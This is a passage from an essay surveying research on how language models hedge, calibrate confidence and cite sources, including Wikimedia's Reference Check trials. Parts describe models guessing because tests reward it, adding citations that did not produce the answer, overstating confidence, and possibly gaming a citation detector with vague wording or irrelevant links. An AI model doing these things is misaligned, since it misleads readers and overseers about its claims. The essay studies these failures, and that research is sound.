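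When a model guesses which palace the user means, no page could support the guess, so the reader needs only a hedge. A hedge on Kalai's birthday would be less useful, because "Kalai may have been born on 3 July" still gives the reader a wrong date.

### When the model is sure but has no source

Hedging is difficult when a claim needs a source and the model's confidence is high, but a search finds nothing. Adding "perhaps" to the sentence about Mengs would misreport that confidence, and stating the claim without comment would hide the missing source. The model can instead keep the claim and add that it found no page to confirm it.

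High confidence is a poor reason to skip the search, because it can come from repetition in the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that after its first stage of training, a model should make mistakes on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes on facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries.

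But this analysis assumes that the training text contains no errors. The lichen figure appears in dozens of articles and popular pages, so a model would probably give it every time and seem very sure of it, although nobody has done the survey. Hedging can't warn the reader about such mistakes, but asking for a source might expose them.

### Measuring a model's confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence in three main ways. One uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the words it generates. If it gives "3" a probability of 0.2, and "July" a probability of 0.5 after "3", the answer "3 July" has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. This takes almost no extra computation, but the result depends on the wording as well as the claim. If a model puts all its probability on one date but splits it equally between "3 July" and "July 3", each answer gets only 0.5. Some companies don't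 let users see these probabilities.

Another method is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. If seven out of ten answers give the same date, the confidence is 0.7, regardless of the wording. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong, although they had told it to answer only if it knew. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), a study of how to reword answers, found that agreement among repeated answers was the most robust of the signals it compared, but the system has to generate several answers to each question.

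The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported 94 percent confidence on average, however good their explanations were. Stated confidence can also reflect the model's decision to answer more than its chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), researchers let models decline questions and compared their stated confidence with word probabilities. Stated confidence leaned further towards the decision to answer than word probabilities did in all eight comparisons when models picked a confidence category, and in seven of eight when they gave a number.

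Models differ in how well their stated confidence tracks their accuracy. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested models on hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini were more accurate when they stated higher confidence, while the other leading models were about as accurate when they stated low confidence as when they stated high confidence.

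A model's confidence is calibrated if 70 percent of the claims it gives 70 percent confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. But calibration alone doesn't tell a reader which claims to doubt. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that attaches 60 percent confidence to every answer and is right 60 percent of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

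AUC measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues report that published values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model that gets 75 of 100 questions right and has well-calibrated confidence with an AUC of 0.71. To cut its error rate from 25 to 5 percent by declining doubtful questions, the model would have to withhold 52 percent of its right answers, or 39 of the 75. Even with an AUC of 0.85, it would have to withhold about 28 percent of them.

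Yona and colleagues therefore want models to give the doubtful answers but hedge them. This works only if the wording of each claim matches the model's confidence in it. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a way to score the match. A program extracts each claim and estimates how certain it sounds, using psychologists' findings on how people interpret words such as "possibly". It then compares that estimate with the model's measured confidence. Suppose readers take "probably" to mean about 70 percent. If the model answers 1968 in seven of ten tries, "It was probably 1968" matches its confidence, while "It was certainly 1968" overstates it by 30 points.

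A model can get a perfect score on this test and still make false claims. If it gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, it should sound certain by this standard.

### Do models hedge when they are wrong?

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, studied the hedges that models add without being asked. They gave 142 factual questions to five models with downloadable weights, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Each question came in a complete form and one that left out what it was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

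Two of the researchers marked whether each answer was right and whether it contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". Leaving aside the cases where a model declined or asked for more information, the reported percentages imply these counts:

| | Hedged | Not hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 72 | 579 |
| Wrong answers | 128 | 390 |

The models hedged 25 percent of their wrong answers and 11 percent of their right ones. Of the hedged answers, 64 percent were wrong, compared with 40 percent of the others. A hedge multiplied the odds of an error by about 2.2, which makes it roughly as informative about errors as a flag from Wikimedia's classifier is about citation need. But the models gave most of their wrong answers without a hedge, and the AUC for identifying wrong answers by their hedges was only 0.56.

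The results for incomplete questions are more worrying. The models asked for the missing information about a third of the time and otherwise mostly guessed. Their error rate rose from 39 percent on complete questions to 52 percent on incomplete ones, but the share of wrong answers they hedged rose only from 22 to 27 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The models said what they had assumed, or mentioned that something was missing, in only 27 of 471 answers.

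The study probably understates hedging. The researchers didn't count "likely" or "generally" as hedges, and they told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged extra words. Fourteen of the questions referred to answer options that the models never saw. The researchers tested no commercial models, and they ran the models with the lowest reasoning setting or no reasoning.

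Still, an AUC of 0.56 is far below the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues report for measured confidence. The questions and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models have usable information about their own errors that the wording of their answers doesn't reflect.

### Training models to hedge better

If the information is there, training could teach models to express it. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* builds example answers whose hedges match the model's confidence, then trains the model on them. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, this improved the match. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* rewrites the model's answers afterwards without changing the model. This consistently worked better than prompting the model to express its uncertainty, but the rewritten wording can only be as good as the confidence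 measure it is based on.

Reinforcement learning can reward accurate confidence directly. One version of the reward in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* is based on the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose that a model is right 60 percent of the time on some kind of question. If it states 90 percent confidence, its average penalty is

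0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.33

If it states 60 percent, the penalty is

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

The penalty is lowest when the model's stated confidence equals the rate at which its answers are right, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating. On mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers, a Qwen3 model trained this way stated confidence that separated right answers from wrong ones better than the untrained version or other leading models did. It is harder to reward accurate confidence about facts that a program can't easily check, such as who commissioned a ceiling.

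Yona and colleagues point out that training on fixed examples is a problem because the right hedge depends on which facts the model has learned, and that changes as training continues. An example that answers "I'm not sure" will train the model to express false doubt if it has since learned the fact. A model can also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure person, without using its own confidence.

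### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests of language models reward guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it would score about 27 points over 10,000 birthday questions, while a model that always said "I don't know" would score 0. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining to answer.

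OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, illustrates this with two of the company's own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column adds a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer:

| Per 100 questions | Declined | Right | Wrong | Usual score | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52 | 22 | 26 | 22 | −4 |
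| o4-mini | 1 | 24 | 75 | 24 | −51 |

By the usual score, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model with a 60 percent chance of being right would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should decline. With an 80 percent chance, it would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer.

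*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, tests how scoring affects the appeal of a simple safeguard. The model answers a question twice and declines if the two answers disagree. On the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, this cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When each error carried a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models, from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, showed the same pattern.

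When the researchers stated the scoring in the question, the safeguard did better even without a penalty. That result is less impressive because, in that condition, they changed the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers instead of declining.

The experiment shows that scoring can make a useful safeguard look bad, but not how much of models' guessing comes from such scores. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes the same limitation in the 2025 paper, which names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but doesn't separate them experimentally. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists training on human approval as another possible cause, since raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

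Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the argument outright. They say that a language model only continues text plausibly and has no internal way to detect that it lacks a fact. In their view, better scoring might change how the model phrases things, but only an outside program that checks claims against structured facts can stop the errors. In their experiments, such a program prevented all false answers.

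The SimpleQA figures count against the strong form of this view. "I don't know" is also a continuation of text, and gpt-5-thinking-mini gave this kind of answer to half of the questions while getting only two fewer right per 100 questions than o4-mini. If it had declined at random, it would have lost many more right answers. The two models differ in other ways, so this is not a clean comparison. A weaker form of the view holds up better, because with the AUC values that Yona and colleagues report, no scoring rule would let a model decline all its errors without also declining many right answers. An outside check avoids this problem only where somebody has already collected the facts.

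Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence target and that a choice between only answering and declining leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

### When a hedge hides a missing source

Wikipedia's editors treat "weasel words" as a fault because they seem to convey something important but leave it vague who said it or how many people agree. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Some people claim" and goes on to say that one diet cola tastes better than others, without identifying those people.

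Farkas and colleagues organized a contest in which 23 teams built programs to detect uncertain sentences in Wikipedia and in biology papers. For Wikipedia, the organizers started from paragraphs that editors had tagged for weasel words. They collected the most common vague phrases from a sample of those paragraphs, then gathered more paragraphs with and without these phrases. Two linguists labelled each sentence, and a third person settled their disagreements, so the editors' tags did not serve as the labels.

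Of the 9,634 Wikipedia test sentences, 2,234 contained weasel words. The best program found 52 percent of these, with a precision of 72 percent and an F1 of 60. On biology papers, the best F1 was 86. The programs are 16 years old, and current ones should do better. Different methods did best on the two kinds of text. Farkas and colleagues suggest this may be because sentences in biology papers follow fairly simple patterns, while weasel wording is diverse. The same word can also be a fault in one Wikipedia sentence and justified in another.

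The two kinds of text also use vague wording for different purposes. A biologist who writes that a protein "may" cause a disease is reporting the state of the evidence. A writer who uses "some people claim" is putting the phrase in place of a citation, not expressing doubt. The linguists' list of weasel words includes "clearly" and "obviously", which make a claim sound more certain.

A chatbot can make the same mistake when it hedges. If it writes "Some scientists estimate that lichens cover 8 percent of the land," it adds unnamed scientists to an unsourced number, even though the sentence sounds careful. With "I found this figure in several places, but no survey behind it," the reader learns what is missing. If a developer trains a model to hedge unsourced claims and rewards any vague phrase as a hedge, the model could end up citing unnamed scientists often.

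### A rule that uses both scores

A system could combine a citation-need score with a confidence score. Let *L* be the cost of a wrong claim, where a right one is worth 1. Following the arithmetic of Kalai and colleagues, the model counts as sure of a claim if its confidence is at least *L*/(1 + *L*). The rule is then:

1. If the need score is below its threshold, state the claim plainly when the model is sure, and hedge it otherwise.
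2. If the need score is at or above its threshold, search for evidence for and against the claim. Cite a page that supports it, or correct the claim if the evidence goes against it.
3. If the search finds nothing, keep the claim when the model is sure and say that no source turned up. Otherwise withdraw it.

Suppose that the need threshold is 0.5 and that a wrong claim costs 3, so the model needs a confidence of 0.75. The scores in this table are invented, and confidence is the share of ten repeated answers that agree:

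| Claim | Need | Confidence | Expected value if stated plainly | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles III commissioned Mengs to paint a ceiling in the palace. | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 | Search, find a museum page and cite it |
| You can walk in without a ticket after four o'clock. | 0.31 | 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 | Hedge, and suggest checking with the palace |
| Adam Kalai was born on 3 July. | 0.88 | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 | Search, find nothing and withdraw it |

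The model would state the Mengs claim without a source if it used only the confidence score. If it used only the need score, it would tell the tourist without hedging that entry is free, because the classifier mislabels that sentence as ordinary advice.

A hedge is still a weak response to the ticket claim, since the palace's website could settle it. Yona and colleagues suggest using low confidence to trigger a search. The need score would then matter mainly for claims the model is sure of, because confidence alone wouldn't trigger a search for those. The rule also fails when both scores are wrong. If a model were sure that Fiji's largest island is Kauai, and the classifier didn't flag the sentence, the system would state it plainly.

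In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the confidence half of such a rule. They told ten models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, from 0 to 100, and let them answer or decline. On the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the models kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose. With penalties of 10 or more, a model should answer only if it is at least 91 percent sure. GPT-5 mini stated an average confidence of 67 percent, but its decisions matched this rule only 26 percent of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

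The researchers then applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence. All ten scores improved. GPT-5 mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But every score was still below 0, the score a model would get by declining every question. The rule was sound, but the stated confidence was too high for it to work well.

Kalai and colleagues tested four models that were more flexible, declining more often as the stated target rose. They used easier questions and mostly different models, and they described the scoring as a reward for declining instead of a penalty for errors. But with penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points, all four models would have scored higher by declining every question.

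Neither experiment used a citation-need score. A test of the full rule would have to compare it with confidence alone on the same answers, counting both the errors caught and the unnecessary searches. The most informative cases would be false claims that a model repeats every time, because confidence can't flag those and a citation-need score might.

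## Whether detecting unsourced claims makes a model more honest

Honesty means asserting only what one believes, with the confidence one has. An honest person can still be wrong or leave out where a claim came from, so honesty differs from accuracy and from openness about sources. If Larson believed the lichen figure when he published it in 1987, he was honest, even though he didn't name Ahmadjian and nobody knows whether the figure is right.

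People disagree about whether a language model believes anything. But researchers can compare its measured confidence with how certain its wording sounds. By this standard, a model is honest about a claim if the two roughly match. In the table, the confidence figures are invented, and the ticket claim happens to be true:

| What the model writes | Confidence | Honest | Accurate | Open about its source |
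|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiji's largest island is Kauai. (No link) | 1.0 | Yes | No | No |
| You can walk into the palace without a ticket after four o'clock. (No link) | 0.4 | No | Yes | No |
| Charles III commissioned Mengs to paint a ceiling there. (Link to a museum page that confirms it) | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### An argument in four premises

A citation-need classifier measures none of these properties. The argument that it could still make a model more honest has four premises:

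1. If a claim needs a source and has none, readers can't check it.
2. A detector can find such claims.
3. A model that learns of them will cite a source, hedge or withdraw the claim.
4. A model that does this is more honest.

Johnson and colleagues similarly expect that training models on tasks such as citation-need detection will serve developers' alignment goals (getting models to behave as intended) as well as Wikipedia's editors.

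### Whether readers can and do check

The position paper *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (2023) supports a weaker version of the first premise, which is that people who don't know where a text came from often can't verify it. Some claims are still easy to check, since anyone can look up who painted a palace ceiling. The lichen figure is harder, because a reader has to trace it through many citations to learn that no survey exists.

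Another objection is that few readers check sources even when they can. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions. Some participants saw answers with one or five numbered citations, and could hover over a number to see a web address. They hovered over a number in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10 percent, and the researchers counted this as a check even if the participant never opened the page.

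A source makes a claim easier to check, but this is less useful in a chatbot's answer than in an encyclopedia. On Wikipedia, a few checks can help many readers, because one editor who finds a bad footnote can fix it for everyone who reads the article later. A chatbot usually writes an answer for one person. If that person finds a bad link, nobody else benefits unless the person reports it and the company acts.

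The second premise is doubtful for now. A flag from Wikimedia's classifier only about doubles the odds that a Wikipedia sentence needs a source, and its accuracy on chatbot text is unknown. Later classifiers may also learn chatbots' citing habits from machine-written articles. Wikimedia's experience with prompting people suggests that asking too often causes problems beyond unnecessary searches, which a defender might say are the only harm from false flags.

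### What people do when asked for a source

Wikimedia has tested the third premise on people with Reference Check, a prompt in its Edit Check tools that asks inexperienced editors for a source. A fixed rule triggers the prompt, so the trials show how people respond to a request for a source, not how well a classifier identifies when a source is needed.

The first trial, from 18 February to 4 April 2024, covered unregistered users and those with up to 100 edits. The software randomly assigned half of them to a version with the prompt. Neisler reports that the share of new-content edits that included a new source and lasted at least 48 hours rose from 19 to 42.4 percent.

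The group with the prompt published about 800 fewer such edits, perhaps because some people gave up. Even if all the missing edits are counted as unsourced, the share is still 39 percent.

The next table covers only edits that met the conditions for the prompt. To revert an edit is to undo it, and the last three rows give the share that someone reverted within 48 hours:

| | No prompt | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
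| Edits | 9,078 | 8,255 |
| Added a source | 6.9% | 39.6% |
| Reverted, all edits | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| Reverted, edits with a source | 9.6% | 14.8% |
| Reverted, edits without a source | 26.7% | 29.1% |

The revert rate rose both for edits with a source and for edits without one, but fell overall. This is possible because the prompt led many people to add a source when they otherwise wouldn't have, and edits with a source are reverted less often. These people's edits were probably worse than those of people who cite without being asked, but better than the edits that still had no source.

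In about half of the edits where the prompt appeared, the editor declined to add a source and gave a reason. Editors chose an option for being uncertain in 14.9 percent of cases and said the information was common knowledge in 12.7 percent.

Others abandoned their edits. With the prompt, the share of attempts that ended in a published edit was 13.5 percentage points lower on phones and 2.3 points lower on computers. These figures compare edits that triggered the prompt with all edits in the other group, including some that already had a source, so they don't isolate the prompt's effect.

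Wikimedia ran a second trial on the English Wikipedia from 8 November to 8 December 2025, described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Run a controlled experiment to evaluate impact of Reference Check at en.wiki*. The first row below compares everyone assigned to each group, while the others concern edits that triggered the prompt or would have done so:

| | Computers, no prompt | Computers, prompt | Phones, no prompt | Phones, prompt |
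|---|---|---|---|---|
| New source added, edit not reverted | 60.5% | 70.6% | 22.0% | 47.8% |
| Reverted within 48 hours | 24.5% | 22.1% | 43.6% | 33.3% |
| Edit completed | 94.0% | 87.6% | 74.1% | 69.4% |

The rise in sources and the fall in completed edits were statistically significant. The fall in reverts was less certain, because the most cautious analysis couldn't rule out chance. Wikimedia decided to turn the prompt on by default for newcomers to the English edition.

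In June 2024, a software change that wasn't planned as an experiment made the prompt appear for long additions to existing paragraphs as well as for new paragraphs. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Measure impact of change to Reference Check logic*, the number of editing sessions with a prompt rose by 46.4 percent, but the number of people who added new content with a source rose by only 10.2 percent. The share of new-content edits with a source fell by 14.8 percent, and the revert rate rose by 19 percent.

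This compared the two weeks before and after the change, so something else may have contributed. The team decided the benefits were too unclear and undid the change.

### From editors to models

The trials only partly support the third premise for people, since most editors who saw the prompt in 2024 still published without a source. Models differ from these editors in several ways.

A person who has just written a sentence may remember where they read the claim, but a model usually has no record of which documents it learned a fact from. When asked for a source, it therefore searches for a page that agrees with what it has already written. The trials' main side effect, people giving up, has no close equivalent in models, although users may lose patience while waiting for extra searches.

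Models don't always comply. Hirsch and colleagues' instruction to a research agent to leave out anything without a citation had only a small effect.

The finding most likely to carry over to language models is that edits are worse when people add sources on request than when they add them unprompted. Within two days, other editors undid about one in seven of the prompted edits that included a source, but a chatbot's user has no such editors. *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, by Wiki Education, which trains people to write for the site, says that a cited source not containing the claim is a common problem in chatbot text.

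### Whether the model's response is more honest

Even if a model responds to every flag, the classifier may have flagged the wrong claims. Suppose an answer about the palace states both the Mengs claim and the ticket claim flatly and without a link. The model has high confidence in the Mengs claim and low confidence in the ticket claim, but the classifier flags only the Mengs claim. If the model then withdraws that claim, it removes an honest statement and leaves the dishonest one in place. If it hedges the claim instead, it becomes less honest, because it expresses doubt it doesn't have.

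The premise works better for a claim such as Kalai's birthday, which needs a source and is also doubtful, so the honest response is to withdraw it. How much a detector helps honesty this way depends on how often the model overstates the claims that the detector flags, which nobody seems to have measured.

Citations complicate the question further because a citation is itself a kind of statement. A link can mean "this page supports the claim" or "I got the claim from this page". A Wikipedia footnote only has to mean the first, since the verifiability policy doesn't require editors to say where they learned the fact. But a reader may take a chatbot's link to mean the second, particularly if the chatbot has just said that it is searching the web.

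A model can honestly add a link after writing a sentence if the link means only that the page supports the claim. But a link added this way is false if it means that the claim came from the page, even when the page is a good source.

### Citations that did not produce the answer

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful if the cited document was among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and causally influenced what the model wrote. If a model writes from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a page that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which the paper calls post-rationalization.

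One experiment tested whether a model would cite a document because it contained words from the answer. Researchers had Command R+, a model built to answer from retrieved documents, answer questions with citations. They then copied a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another document and asked again. Adding the phrase to a document unrelated to the question should not make the model cite it.

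The model cited 12 percent of the documents that had originally been random, 57 percent of those it had judged relevant but not cited before, and 55 percent of those it had already cited for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, note that such percentages need a comparison with what the model does without the added words. This comparison is essential for documents that the answer already cites. In their version of the test, the researchers chose documents that a small Qwen model already cited, so its citation rate without the added words was 100 percent. With the added words, it cited them somewhere in its answer 79 to 90 percent of the time, which would look alarming without the comparison.

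In their main test, the researchers added four words from the model's sentence to a retrieved passage that the sentence did not cite. In one case, the model correctly wrote that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model then gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still available.

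On three question sets based on Wikipedia, the citation moved in this way for 145 of 1,123 claims (13 percent). On a fourth set, based on other web pages, it did so for 3 percent.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may just be following instructions, since it was told to answer only from the passages and the added words are in the passage. The test also doesn't show that the answer came from memory, since the model could have learned about Ledger from the right article and then chosen the citation by matching words. Either way, the citation doesn't reliably show where the answer came from.

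This is a problem for the fourth premise. Wallat and colleagues think that a model answering from memory should either cite itself or give no citation. A citation-need detector would flag an answer with no citation. If the model then searches for a page to cite, the citation is unfaithful by their definition, because the page can't have influenced a sentence that was already written. The model can avoid this by rewriting the sentence from what it finds, or by labelling the link as a page that confirms the claim.

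### How citations affect readers' trust

Citations seem to raise trust even when they are bad. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people, chosen to represent American adults, AI-written answers to nine questions on subjects such as vaccines and immigration. Participants randomly assigned to see reference links trusted the answers more and were more willing to share them, and it made no difference whether the references were valid, broken or invented. These participants also clicked more and spent longer on the results, so references did encourage some checking.

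Another version used coloured highlighting to show where the model was more or less certain. The highlighting lowered trust, even when it marked high-confidence passages as well as doubtful ones. A company that wants people to trust its chatbot therefore has a reason to provide links rather than show honestly where the model is unsure.

Ding and colleagues also found that citations raised trust, and that five citations raised it no more than one did. But people trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant links. When they checked a random link, they rated the answer at 7.55 out of 10 on average, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no links. The studies' results on bad links may differ because Ding and colleagues took the random links from other people's questions, so the web address could reveal that the page was on another subject.

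Neither study suggests that a model needs good links to gain most readers' trust. A model could state its confidence accurately and still mislead readers with a link that doesn't support its claim.

### How a model could satisfy the detector

Suppose developers train a model with a penalty of 1 for each sentence that the classifier flags and that has no link. The model could avoid the penalty in several ways. The probabilities below are invented, and the threshold for a flag is 0.5:

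| What the model does with the Mengs claim | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| States it without a link | 0.81 | 1 |
| Finds a museum page that confirms it and links to it | 0.81 | 0 |
| Writes "Famous artists decorated the ceilings" | 0.35 | 0 |
| Leaves it out | – | 0 |
| Links to the palace's page on opening hours | 0.81 | 0 |

Only the museum link gives readers what the developers wanted, but it is also the only one of these responses that depends on a successful search. If the search succeeds 70 percent of the time and the model otherwise leaves the claim as it was, the average penalty is 0.3. The last three responses always avoid the penalty, so training would favour them.

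Replacing a claim with a vague sentence is honest, since the sentence is true and the model presumably believes it, but the reader learns less and has less to check. Leaving the claim out is also honest. Adding an irrelevant link is dishonest because a citation implies either that the page supports the claim or that the model got the claim from it, and neither is true.

No published experiment seems to have trained a model against a citation-need detector, so it isn't clear that models would learn these tricks. Training with other rewards provides only indirect evidence. Khan and Bhuyan ran their test on three search agents trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. Two showed no clear change in how faithfully they cited, and the third did slightly worse than the original model on one of the four sets of questions. The test could have missed differences smaller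 than about seven points, and the agents couldn't run their own searches. The result suggests that learning to answer correctly doesn't also teach a model to cite faithfully.

Training on people's preferences could directly reward irrelevant links. In Miroyan, Wu and colleagues' *Search Arena* (2025), users compared pairs of answers from chatbots with web search and cast about 12,000 votes. For 800 conversations, a language model checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. The same normalized increase in citations was associated with 1.33 times the odds of winning for supporting citations and 1.31 times for irrelevant ones (coefficients of 0.285 and 0.273). This is only a correlation, and answers with more citations may be better in other ways.

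Experts seem harder to impress with citations. According to *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, researchers clearly preferred relevant citations that matched the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 SciArena votes and found that researchers preferred answers with fewer citations but more varied sources.

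Developers often use language models instead of people to compare answers. Hou and colleagues tested four such models, which preferred varied citations more strongly than the researchers did, even though the models couldn't open the sources. A model that sees only the answer has little basis for judging whether a linked source supports the claim.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest using their test as a penalty during training. The program would add words from the model's answer to an uncited passage, run the model again, and penalize it if the citation moved. This takes little compute and needs no second model as a judge, but they haven't tried it. A model could avoid the penalty by always citing the first passage, regardless of its content. The penalty would have to be combined with a check that the cited page supports the claim, and neither would prevent vague wording.

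### An experiment to test the whole argument

An experiment could start with one model and several hundred questions. Some should have answers that are easy to source, some should have answers with no public source, such as private birthdays, and some should concern popular errors that the model repeats every time. The model would write a draft of each answer and then revise it under one of four conditions:

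| Condition | What the model receives with its draft |
|---|---|
| No flags | A request to revise |
| Detector | The sentences that the classifier flags |
| Random | The same number of sentences, picked at random |
| Low confidence | The same number of sentences, chosen because the model's repeated answers agree least |

The random condition is needed because any request to look again at a sentence might improve it. Without this comparison, researchers could mistake the effect of the request for an effect of the detector. A similar mistake occurred in the early tests of citations, where the added words got credit for citations that would have been there anyway.

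To test the first premise, participants would get a few minutes to find the errors in each answer. If sources help readers check, participants should find more errors in answers with supporting links, and should trust answers with irrelevant links less. To test the second, a separate group who hadn't seen the flags would use a written rule to mark which sentences need a source. To test the third, that group would also record whether the model cited, hedged, withdrew or merely reworded each flagged claim.

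Researchers need to measure honesty separately. They could ask the model each question ten times without any flags, and compare its confidence in each claim with how certain the final answer sounds. They would also check whether the linked pages support the claims, and count the specific, correct claims in each answer.

If the argument is right, the model will match its wording to its confidence better in the detector condition than in the random one, without losing many correct claims. If it does just as well in the low-confidence condition, a citation-need detector makes the model no more honest than a confidence measure does, though it might still help readers check claims. If only the number of links rises, the model has at best become more open about its sources.

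The researchers would then train copies of the model with the detector's penalty and repeat the measurements. If the flags disappear while the number of specific claims falls or the share of unsupported links rises, the model has learned to avoid flags without becoming more honest. The experiment would need to be large. Khan and Bhuyan had about 300 to 900 claims for each model and set of questions, enough to detect differences of about seven points. Detecting a difference half that size would take roughly four times as many claims.
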